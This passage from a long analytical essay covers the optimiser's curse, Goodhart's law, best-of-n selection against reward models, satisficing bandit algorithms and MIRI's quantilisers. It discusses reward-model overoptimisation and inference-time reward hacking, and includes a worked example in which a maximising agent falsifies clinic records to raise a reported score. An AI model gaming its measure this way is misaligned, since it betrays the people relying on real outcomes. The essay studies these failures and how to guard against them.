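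With normal errors of a single size, this ratio keeps growing as the estimate rises, so a higher estimate is always a better sign. This holds for any prior if the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never bends upwards. Normal, uniform and logistic noise are all log-concave. The mixture of careful and careless errors is not, because the logarithm of its density drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

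### Top performers and survivors

Management researchers have studied the same effect in people and firms, with performance as the estimate and skill as the true value. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) argue that the highest performers may not have the highest expected skill. Skill can produce a very good result, but an extreme one may be nearly impossible without luck. Someone who copies the most successful firm may therefore learn less than someone who copies a slightly less successful one.

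Denrell and Fang (2010) make a related argument about forecasters in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. Correctly predicting that an unlikely product will be a huge success can indicate poor judgement, even though it seems impressive. Forecasters who make wild predictions are more likely than cautious ones to have predicted any given surprise.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that repeated selection can favour the lucky. In their simulation, 50 firms each have a skill of 1 or 0, with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that stays the same throughout the firm's life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. Denrell and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of two kinds of luck.

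When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of high-skill firms among survivors rose steadily. When it followed a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces enormous values much more often, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to the initial 50%. In this second case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20.

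The next table shows why. Because luck never changes, a firm survives long only if its performance is above a threshold that keeps rising. The table gives the share of high-skill firms among those above each threshold, calculated under the same assumptions for randomly drawn firms.

| Performance threshold | Normal luck | Luck from the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
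| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 53% |

Denrell and colleagues prove that the share returns to 50% as the threshold rises if and only if the luck has a long tail. A distribution has a long tail if, for any fixed positive amount y, the chance that a value above c also exceeds c + y approaches 1 as c grows. With such luck, an extra unit of skill hardly improves a firm's chance of passing a very high threshold.

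If each firm's luck changes independently in every period, the share of skilled firms rises under both distributions, because firms must pass a new test each period and the early tests, which have moderate thresholds, are informative about skill. By the same reasoning, the foundation could learn much more from a second, independent study of its leading projects than from applying a stricter cut-off to its existing estimates.

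Average performance in the simulation keeps improving even while skill declines, because lasting luck helps a firm's results as much as skill does. Someone who only wants to own successful firms has no reason to mind the decline, but it matters to someone who wants to copy what those firms do. The foundation is in the same position as the person copying, because an error in an estimate doesn't help the people a project is meant to help.

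### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for true values of any size. They consider all options with an estimate of at least t and ask what happens to the average true value of these options as t rises. Under certain conditions it returns to the average of all options, so that selecting ever more strictly ends up no better than choosing at random. The conditions are these:

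- The errors are independent of the true values.
- The true values have a finite average.
- The errors are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is extremely large, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it.
- The true values have a much lighter tail than the errors. As t grows, the chance of a true value above t has to become small compared with the chance of an error above t, by a factor that grows faster than t itself.

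Suppose one project is worth 2 and another is worth 0, and each needs an estimate of at least 10 to pass. The better project then needs an error of at least 8, and the other needs an error of at least 10. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the better project is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, with the chance of an error above x proportional to 1/x², the better project is only 1.56 times as likely to pass. This ratio falls to 1.04 with a threshold of 100 and to 1.004 with a threshold of 1,000. When errors have this heavy tail, passing a very high threshold therefore barely changes the foundation's beliefs about the project.

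In the 1970s, the Bayesian statisticians Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan studied the same problem for single observations. They examined what an analyst should conclude from an observation far from what her prior led her to expect. If the errors have heavier tails than the prior, her posterior distribution returns to the prior as the observation becomes more extreme, so she rejects the observation as an outlier. If the prior has the heavier tails, she should believe the observation and give up the prior. A foundation that thinks a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest therefore has more reason to believe an astonishing estimate.

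Light-tailed errors have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true values and their tail shrinks fast enough, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the estimate required for selection rises, provided the true values have no upper limit. The errors in the careless studies are large but still follow a bell curve, so this result applies to them and explains why the posterior mean eventually rises again in that example.

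Independence is essential, and it is the condition that real estimates are most likely to break. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with unbiased, light-tailed errors. True values follow the usual bell curve, but only ordinary options, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. Their errors are normal with variance 4, and the foundation knows the value of every other option exactly. An estimate above 6 is then about a million times as likely to come from an overrated ordinary option as from one that really is that good. However high the foundation sets its threshold, it ends up with options worth no more than about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the ordinary options need slightly smaller errors to pass.)

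The theorem about thresholds applies to satisficing. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues remark that choosing among all options above t could describe a satisficer who picks an acceptable option at random. If errors are heavy-tailed, such a satisficer can set the threshold too high.

### Searching more widely

A maximiser who looks at more options selects more strictly, even if she never sets a threshold. In the standard model, where a higher estimate is always a better sign, this only helps her. The next table gives the average true value of the chosen project when 5% of the studies are careless. The corrected maximiser knows what proportion of the studies are careless, but not which ones.

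| Number of projects | Naive maximising | Corrected maximising |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.84 |

With ten projects, the naive maximiser loses little by ignoring the risk of careless studies, because there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is careless. With a hundred, about five are careless. The highest of five careless estimates averages 5.9 and the highest of 95 careful ones averages 2.8, so the naive maximiser usually picks a project with a careless study. It would do better to discard eighty of the hundred projects at random before choosing. The corrected maximiser keeps gaining from a wider search, but never by much more than 1.84, the highest posterior mean that any plausible estimate can have.

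In this example, a wider search gives rare errors more chances to occur. A wider search can also bring in options unlike those the estimates were designed for. A formula that predicts the cost of houses from their floor area may work well for every house in a town but fail for a palace. Someone who uses it to look for the most valuable building will probably choose the palace.

### Goodhart's law

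Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four kinds, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to the scores that AI developers use to judge a language model's answers. Two of them concern errors like the foundation's:

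- Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the true value plus noise. Selecting for a high measure partly selects for noise, so the true value is lower than the measure suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation between the measure and the true value holds in the ordinary range but breaks down at the extremes.

The optimiser's curse is the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues derive the same correction as Smith and Winkler for the case in which both value and noise are normally distributed. In that case, a higher measure still predicts a higher true value on average. If true value falls as the measure rises, either the noise is not normally distributed, as with the careless studies, or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

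Their example of extremal Goodhart is answer length. If longer answers are usually better in the data used to build the score, the score may rise indefinitely with length, even after more words stop helping. The two remaining kinds are causal Goodhart, in which the measure and the value are correlated but raising the measure does not raise the value, and adversarial Goodhart, in which someone manipulates the measure.

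### Choosing the best of n answers

Language models let researchers measure how true value changes as a search widens. In a method called best-of-n, a model writes n answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, scores each one. The system returns the answer with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score estimates how good people would find the answer. Best-of-n is therefore naive maximising over n options, and researchers can widen the search as far as they like by increasing n.

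She also needs to know the true values, and asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true values. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the labels for testing, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then chose answers using a smaller model's score and checked them against the gold score.

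As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain over an answer chosen without selection. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection moves the answers from the language model's usual output. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

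The decline is gradual because d grows very slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, the gain would not fall to zero until about n = 5 million, assuming the curve still held there. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. The experiment is limited because the gold model only approximates what people want. It does not measure mistakes that the gold model shares with people's real judgements, or mistakes that people make when labelling.

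*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have also observed the same rise and fall when they train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper defines overoptimisation strictly. It includes only cases where the true reward falls as the measured reward rises, so a growing gap between the two is not enough.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. An answer's true value in this test is whether it is correct, so no gold model is needed. They used a publicly available reward model to choose among the answers from each of several language models. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

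They also explain how a reward model that is accurate on average can fail in this way:

1. Let ε² be the average squared error of the scores on the answers a language model ordinarily writes.
2. Best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as before, since the answer has to be one of the n that the model wrote.
3. The average squared error on the chosen answers is therefore at most nε², and their typical error is at most √n × ε.

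If true quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the typical error of the chosen answer is at most 0.1 when n is 4. The limit rises to 0.5 when n is 100 and to 1 when n is 400, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues' limit on the regret adds this growing term to another that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The best n balances the two terms. This limit covers the worst case, and results are much better when the scores have independent, normal errors. But Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the regret does grow about as fast as √n × ε.

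In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the measured score equal to the true one for most of them. Among the answers with the highest scores, they reversed the relation, so that a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when this affected only the top 5%, best-of-n performed noticeably worse once n reached about 50. A rule that picks at random but favours higher scores, by an amount tuned in advance, then achieved a true reward about 10% higher.

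A fault in 5% of the answers has such a large effect because those answers get the highest scores, and the search returns the answer with the highest score. The chance that the highest of n scores falls in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for n = 10 and 92% for n = 50. A reward model could score 95% of randomly chosen test answers exactly right and still be wrong about nearly every answer the system returns.

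Their other experiment was closer to practice. They treated the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward, and trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its judgements, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, so a moderate n gave the best result. In others, selecting by the small model's score lowered the true reward from the start, so the best policy was not to select.

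Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the good answers are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles by score, together with the top 0.1%. The chance of choosing a good one is 20% for n = 1, 30% for n = 3, 3% for n = 20 and 63% for n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is a reasonable description of a score that works except at the very top, but someone who sees the average true reward start to fall as n grows cannot be sure that it will never recover.

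### Why the true value falls

The experiments show that the true value can fall, but either heavy-tailed errors or extremal Goodhart could cause the decline. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used one of them to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores of the written passages looked approximately normal. On the random strings, one model's scores also looked approximately normal, but the other's were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores and found none high enough to suggest a heavy tail.

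Kwa and colleagues' theorems imply that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, selection should keep improving the answers. Since Gao and colleagues saw a decline, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. This fits the extremal explanation, but the evidence is indirect because Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores, not errors. They also acknowledge that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

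The distinction matters because developers often guard against the problem by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour as it is trained to earn high scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty offers no protection against heavy-tailed errors. A model can give a wildly overrated answer one time in a million, which hardly changes its overall behaviour but can raise its average score by any amount if the answer is overrated enough. Limiting scores to a fixed range would prevent this, but it would be a bad idea where the true values are also heavy-tailed. A system that trades shares, for example, might then be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

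The obvious precaution with best-of-n is to stop at the n where true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues provide a method for finding that n, but it requires the true scores of a sample of answers. Huang and colleagues doubt that a developer can know the right n in practice, especially since it may differ between questions. They propose a rule that limits how much more likely selection can make any one answer, and prove that its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. In their test on the school mathematics problems, the rule's accuracy did not fall as n increased.

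## How the two satisficing rules perform on noisy estimates

Overestimated options are more likely to pass a threshold, even when the errors are small and normally distributed. If every option has a true value of 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, any option that passes a threshold above 0 does so only because of its error.

| Threshold | Share of options that pass | Average overestimate of those that pass |
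|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 |

A satisficer with a threshold of 1 is therefore about as badly misled as a maximiser with ten such options, whose expected disappointment is 1.54. With a hundred options, the maximiser's expected disappointment rises to 2.51. The satisficer's stays at 1.53 if she picks at random among the options that pass or takes the first one she finds, but if she takes the highest of them, she is maximising.

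Projects that pass a threshold on estimates also often have true values below it. In the standard model, about 24% of projects have an estimate of at least 1. Their true values average 0.92, and only 45% are worth 1 or more. A foundation that wants projects with an expected value of at least 1 has to apply the threshold to the posterior mean, which in this model means requiring an estimate of at least 2.

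### Ten projects with equally noisy estimates

Suppose the foundation picks at random among the projects whose estimates reach its threshold, and picks the project with the highest estimate if none do. The next table gives its average results in the standard model with ten projects.

| Threshold | Chance that at least one passes | Estimate of the funded project | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
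| 0 | 99.9% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.11 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 16% | 2.17 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| None (naive maximising) | – | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 1, the foundation's average disappointment is 0.88, less than the maximiser's 1.09, but the project it funds is also worth only 0.88 on average. The two figures are equal in every row because an estimate in this model is, on average, half value and half error. Any rule that uses only the estimates therefore loses a unit of value for each unit of disappointment it avoids. The results improve as the threshold rises only because the rule becomes closer to maximising. At a threshold of 3, no project passes 84% of the time, and the foundation then takes the highest estimate.

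A satisficing foundation can instead commission the studies one at a time and stop at the first estimate of at least 1. It gets the same 0.88 but needs about four studies instead of ten, so it does better than the maximiser if each study costs more than about 0.03 units of value.

### When some studies are careless

Satisficing with a threshold can do better than naive maximising when a very high estimate is a bad sign, as in the example where 5% of the studies are careless. Suppose three projects in that example have estimates of 2, 3 and 5. A naive maximiser picks the one with 5 and gets 0.22 on average, while a corrected maximiser picks the one with 3 and gets 1.80. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 who picks one of the three at random gets 1.18.

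These three estimates are hand-picked, so the next table gives averages over all the estimates the model can produce. The satisficer again has a threshold of 2 and takes the option with the highest estimate if none passes.

| Number of projects | Naive maximising | Satisficing, threshold of 2 | Corrected maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 1.78 |
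| 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.38 | 1.84 |

With ten projects, the satisficer does barely better than the naive maximiser, because their choices can differ only when two or more projects pass, which happens less than 10% of the time. With a thousand projects, she gets three times as much as the maximiser. About fifty projects pass, and roughly two thirds of those have had careful studies, but the maximiser nearly always picks one that hasn't.

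The satisficer's advantage depends on where she sets the threshold. With a thousand projects, a threshold of 1 would give her 1.17, a threshold of 3 would give her 0.72, and a threshold of 5 would give her only 0.30, which is worse than naive maximising.

A foundation that can't model its errors doesn't know whether it faces the standard model or the one with careless studies. With a hundred projects, naive maximising yields 1.77 in the first model and 0.74 in the second, while satisficing with a threshold of 2 yields 1.32 and 1.38. Satisficing therefore yields 0.45 less than naive maximising in the standard model and 0.64 more in the one with careless studies. It is the better choice if the foundation thinks there is at least about a 42% chance that some studies are careless in this way.

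This supports satisficing, but only to a limited extent. Anyone who could state the 42% could also put both models into a prior and correct the estimates, which would do at least as well on average. The protection comes from not favouring the most extreme estimates, and a foundation can do that without satisficing. It could discard every estimate above 3 as too good to be true and then take the highest that remains. With a thousand projects, this would yield about 1.8 when some studies are careless and about 1.5 in the standard model, more than the threshold of 2 yields in either case. The foundation would need some idea of where estimates stop being believable, but it would also need that to avoid setting a satisficing threshold as high as 5.

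### Close to an inflated best

If the comparative rule measures from the highest estimate, its benchmark is too high on average. In the standard model, the highest estimate averages 2.18, while the value of the best project averages 1.54. If the foundation wants a project within 1 unit of the best, its cut-off therefore averages 1.18 instead of 0.54.

Correcting the estimates doesn't give the right benchmark either. The highest posterior mean averages 1.09, which is the average true value of the project the foundation would choose. The best project is worth more on average, since one of the other nine may be better than the chosen one. To estimate the best project's value, the foundation would have to consider all ten posterior distributions together.

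One careless study can also easily mislead the comparative rule, because the rule's cut-off, unlike an absolute threshold, rises with the highest estimate. Of the projects with estimates of 2, 3 and 5, only the last is within 1 unit of the highest, so the comparative satisficer chooses it and gets 0.22, as the naive maximiser does. A 90% rule gives the same result. A wider search makes the problem worse. With a thousand projects, the highest estimate averages about 11.5, and any others within 1 unit of it almost certainly come from careless studies too. Applying the margin to the posterior means solves the problem but requires a model of the errors.

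When the errors are well behaved, a margin about as large as the noise takes in projects that could plausibly be better than the one with the highest estimate. In the standard model, a project whose estimate is 1 unit below the highest still has a 31% chance of being the better of the two. On average, 2.5 of the ten projects fall within that margin, including the top one. Picking among them at random, ignoring the differences in their estimates, yields 0.96, which is 0.13 less than maximising.

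The foundation could use that freedom to choose the project that is quickest to start or easiest to evaluate. Doing so is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds 0.13 on average. A maximiser would reach a similar result by including speed and ease in the estimates, but a satisficer using the margin does not need to value them exactly.

### Indifference zones

Statisticians use a similar margin when they plan experiments to find the best of several options. The experimenter chooses a difference δ that is too small to matter to her, called the indifference zone. She works out how many observations she needs to pick the best option with, say, 95% probability whenever it beats all the others by at least δ. If another option is within δ of the best, that probability is not guaranteed.

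The hardest case covered by the guarantee is the one in which every other option is exactly δ below the best. With ten options and independent, normal errors of standard deviation σ, the experimenter needs about

11.7 × (σ/δ)²

observations of each. If σ is 1, a foundation that cares about differences of 1 unit needs 12 studies per project. For differences of 0.5 it needs 47, and for differences of 0.1 it needs 1,169. Halving the margin quadruples the work. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, cite a bound with the same pattern for finding an option within ε of the best, where the number of observations grows in proportion to 1/ε².

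Here the margin reduces the effort of choosing, as Simon's threshold did, but it makes the choice reliable only if there are enough studies. With only one study per project, the foundation can ignore small differences but can't be confident of noticing large ones.

### Good enough by rank

In 1992, the engineer Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues proposed a different way of relaxing the goal, called ordinal optimisation. They were concerned with designs for factories and communication networks, where there may be far too many options to examine and one accurate evaluation can require a long simulation. *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization* (Lau and Ho, 1997) defines "good enough" by rank, for example as the top 5% of all designs. This differs from both of Hurka's definitions because a design's rank doesn't show how good it is or how far it is from the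 best.

*Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, gives two reasons why the method works. The first is that order is easier to estimate than value, just as someone holding two boxes can usually tell which is heavier without knowing by how much. Suppose one project is worth 1 unit more than another and each study has an error of standard deviation 1. With one study of each project, the foundation ranks them wrongly 24% of the time. With four this falls to 8%, and with sixteen to 0.2%. The typical error in each project's estimated value falls much more slowly, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of a wrong ranking also falls slowly when the projects are nearly equal, but confusing them then does little harm.

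Second, a softer goal is much easier to reach. If a designer draws 1,000 designs at random, the chance that none is in the top 5% is about 5 in 10²³. The designer then picks a shortlist and asks how likely it is to contain at least one good enough design. Lau and Ho call this the alignment probability.

Even a shortlist picked at random can have a good chance of including one of the best options. Suppose 12 of 200 options are picked at random. The chance that the first pick misses the true top 12 is 188/200. If it does, the chance that the second also misses is 187/199, and so on. Multiplying the twelve fractions gives about 0.47, so the chance of including at least one of the top 12 is about 53%. With 1,000 designs, Lau and Ho calculate that 48 random picks have a 90% chance of including one of the top 48, and 67 have a 99% chance of including one of the top 67.

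Blind picking is the limiting case of infinite noise, so estimates that carry any information should do better. In a demonstration from *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, 200 designs have true costs of 1 to 200, and the observer sees each cost plus a random error between 0 and 100. On average, about five of the twelve designs with the lowest observed costs are among the twelve with the lowest true costs, and at least one almost certainly is.

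The 53% is the chance that the shortlist contains at least one of the top 12 options. Someone who had to pick one of the twelve blindly chosen options, still without information, would have only a 6% chance of getting one of the top 12. The shortlist is useful if she can study it more carefully, and Lau and Ho present the method as a way to narrow a search before using other methods. Chin (2019) similarly describes it as a complement to traditional methods for problems where there is little hope of finding the optimum.

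A high-ranking design may also be poor if only a handful of designs are any good. Lau and Ho acknowledge that in a search space of 10 billion designs, one in the top 1% can still have 100 million designs ahead of it. The calculations also assume that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every design, which the foundation can't assume if it has studied some projects carefully and others roughly.

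### Learning by trying

If the foundation can choose repeatedly instead of just once, and observe the results each time, trying an option reduces the noise in its estimate. Researchers study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each round, the player picks a machine (an "arm") and sees a noisy reward. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of an operator trying different settings for a cloud service, who wants at least 99% of requests to meet a time limit but doesn't need the fastest configuration.

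Researchers usually add up the regret over all rounds. For a learner with no special knowledge of the rewards, this total must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and one arm's average reward is 0.5 below the best arm's. A good learner will try the worse arm roughly 55 times in a thousand rounds and 110 times in a million. The learner can never stop checking entirely, because an arm that looks worse might only have had unlucky results.

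Satisficing regret is measured from a threshold S instead of the best arm. In each round, the player adds

max(S − v, 0)

where v is the true value of the arm she picks. She loses nothing by choosing an arm at or above the threshold, however much better another might be. Feng and colleagues report that an algorithm called SAT-UCB, published by Thomas Michel and others, keeps the expected total below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, provided some arm exceeds the threshold. If none does, its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically.

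A simpler algorithm of Michel's shows how such a limit is possible. The player tries every arm once. If any arm's average reward so far is at least S, she picks the arm with the highest average. Otherwise she picks at random. An arm whose true value is below S may pass by luck, but as she keeps playing it, its average moves towards its true value and eventually falls below S. Suppose S is 0.5 and an arm pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The chance that its average is at least 0.5 is 15% after 25 tries, about 3% after 100, and less than 0.01% after 400. The average of an arm that is good enough may never fall below S, in which case the player never picks at random again.

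*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) gives a bound for this algorithm. When the values don't change over time, it is proportional to the sum, over all arms below the threshold, of

g × (1 + 1/g² + 1/h²)

Here g is how far the arm falls short of the threshold and h is how far the best arm exceeds it. Each bad arm contributes 20 to the sum if both gaps are 0.1, but 200 if both are 0.01, because with smaller gaps the player needs far longer to tell which side of the threshold an arm is on. The same bound can hold when the values change, but only if one arm stays above the threshold throughout and the player has time to identify the bad arms before any of them becomes good enough.

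Feng and colleagues' own algorithm, SELECT, removes the dependence on g. Each round has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and choose one of the arms it tried, at random, as a candidate.
2. Try the candidate a set number of times.
3. Keep playing it until its lower confidence bound falls below the threshold, then start a new round.

The lower confidence bound is the arm's average minus an allowance for error, which shrinks as the tries accumulate. A candidate's average must therefore exceed the threshold by a margin that reflects the remaining noise. A one-off satisficer who accepts a raw estimate just above the threshold makes no such allowance. When some arm exceeds the threshold, SELECT's expected satisficing regret has a fixed limit that depends on h, the gap between the best arm's value and the threshold. Feng and colleagues also prove that with K arms no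 algorithm can guarantee regret below a figure proportional to K/h. Setting the threshold just below the best arm's value therefore raises the regret that a player must risk, while a lower threshold reduces it but lets the player settle for a worse arm.

A limit on average regret still permits occasional very large losses. Feng and colleagues show that these losses can be too common under SELECT, and offer a modified version, SELECT-LITE, that makes them rare while keeping the average bounded. For ordinary regret, a learner can't have both logarithmic average regret and such rare large losses. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) extends bounded satisficing regret to plans made up of several simultaneous choices, and *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) treats choices that use up a limited budget.

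These guarantees hold only if the player keeps testing her choice. Feng and colleagues point out that if she explores and then commits permanently to one arm, there is always a small chance that the arm is below the threshold, so her expected loss grows with every round. Reverdy and colleagues had earlier let the player stop exploring once she was confident enough that an arm was satisfactory, but they built this confidence into their measure of regret. A foundation that makes a single irrevocable grant commits itself in the same way as the player who stops exploring, but it has only one estimate to go on.

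The bounds also don't measure how much better the player could have done. If the threshold is 0.5 and the arms are worth 0.6 and 0.9, she can play the first arm forever with no satisficing regret, even though her ordinary regret grows by 0.3 a round.

### Satisficing against Thompson sampling

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a rule that can satisfy both measures if the threshold is set suitably. For each arm, the rule multiplies the number of tries by the average reward minus the threshold, then picks the arm with the highest score. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With a threshold of 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the rule picks the arm it has tried less. With a threshold of 0.3, they are 0.7 and 0.6, so it picks the arm it has tried more. They explain the second choice as caution about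 "spuriously satisfactory" arms, whose averages are above the threshold although their true values are below it.

They prove that if some arm exceeds the threshold, the rule eventually always chooses such an arm. If the threshold also lies halfway between the best and second-best arms, they find that even ordinary regret stays finite, although they acknowledge that their proof relies on approximations. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic minimum, which applies to learners with no knowledge of the rewards, because placing the threshold between the top two arms requires considerable knowledge of those rewards.

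In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) show that the rule is equivalent to pulling each arm's average towards the threshold, then choosing the arm with the highest adjusted average. This resembles a Bayesian correction with the threshold in place of the prior mean. Each arm's own average is weighted by the arm's share of all tries so far, so if the player stops choosing an arm, its adjusted average drifts back towards the threshold. If the threshold is higher than any arm can reach, the adjusted averages of neglected arms keep rising towards it, and the player never settles on one arm.

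Shinriki and colleagues tested this with eight arms that paid 1 or 0, with probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averaged the ordinary regret over 1,000 runs. With the threshold halfway between the probabilities of the two best arms, the rule had less regret than SAT-UCB+, an experimental variant of SAT-UCB. With a threshold of 1, which no arm could reliably reach, its regret grew steadily every round. A version that lowered the threshold in response to the evidence, as Simon's searchers lower their aspiration levels, avoided most of this regret and again beat SAT-UCB+.

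They also ran Thompson sampling, a standard maximising method. It keeps a probability distribution for the value of each arm, draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw, so it tries uncertain arms often at first and less often as evidence accumulates. Shinriki and colleagues include it only as a baseline and don't claim that any satisficing rule beats it. Feng and colleagues report better results than Thompson sampling for most combinations of gaps they tried, using a version of SELECT built to keep satisficing regret low. Thompson sampling has no threshold and keeps looking for the best arm, so it uses some tries to compare arms that are all good enough, which doesn't reduce satisficing regret.

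The two approaches can also be combined. In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) modify a learner based on Thompson sampling so that it aims for an action close to the best, as a comparative satisficer would. A setting determines how much value it may give up to reduce what it has to learn, and its behaviour ranges from that of the original learner at one extreme to acting at random at the other. They found that the modified learner could reach optimal behaviour faster than the original when optimal behaviour was feasible, but the setting has to be tuned separately for each problem.

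## Choosing at random among the top-ranked options, and aiming at a target level

Picking at random among acceptable projects gives a satisficer some protection against careless studies. Some AI researchers have designed rules that use this kind of randomness on purpose. They worry about artificial agents whose utility function leaves out something important, such as a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Such a system can badly overestimate some plans, and its designers may not know which ones.

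### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The rule, described in MIRI's *New paper*, starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. The quantiliser ranks the options by estimated value, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

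Suppose a program has to choose a campaign to raise a clinic's reported vaccination rate. The base distribution describes what the clinic's managers would do, and q is 10%.

| Plan | Chance that a manager chooses it | Estimated rise in the reported rate (points) | Chance that the quantiliser chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the records | 0.1% | 40 | 1% |
| Visit people at home | 3.9% | 12 | 39% |
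| Send text messages | 16% | 9 | 60% |
| Put up posters | 80% | 5 | 0% |

The first two plans make up 4% of the base probability, so the quantiliser takes 6 of the 16 percentage points for text messages to reach 10%. It then divides each share by 10% so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A maximiser falsifies the records, and if that does hidden harm equivalent to 200 points, its true result is −160. The quantiliser averages 8.5 and a manager 5.7. But a 1% quantiliser would falsify the records one time in ten and average −5.2, so quantilising helps only if q is not too small.

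MIRI describes quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing, but a quantiliser's cut-off is a rank within the base distribution, which is neither absolute nor comparative, the two kinds Hurka distinguishes. An absolute threshold of 9 points would permit the first three plans and leave the satisficer free to falsify the records. A comparative rule with a margin of 10 points would permit only falsification, because no other plan comes within 10 points of 40. Under a cut-off by rank, whether a plan is permitted also depends on how common the other plans are. If managers visited people at home 20% of the time, a 10% quantiliser would never send text messages, although their estimated value would not have changed. Ordinal optimisation also defines "good enough" by rank, but it produces a shortlist for further study, whereas a quantiliser acts on its random pick and its safety depends on the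 probabilities it uses.

### The bound on hidden costs

Let D(a) be the base probability of option a, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) the amount by which its estimated value exceeds its true value. Suppose c(a) is never negative.

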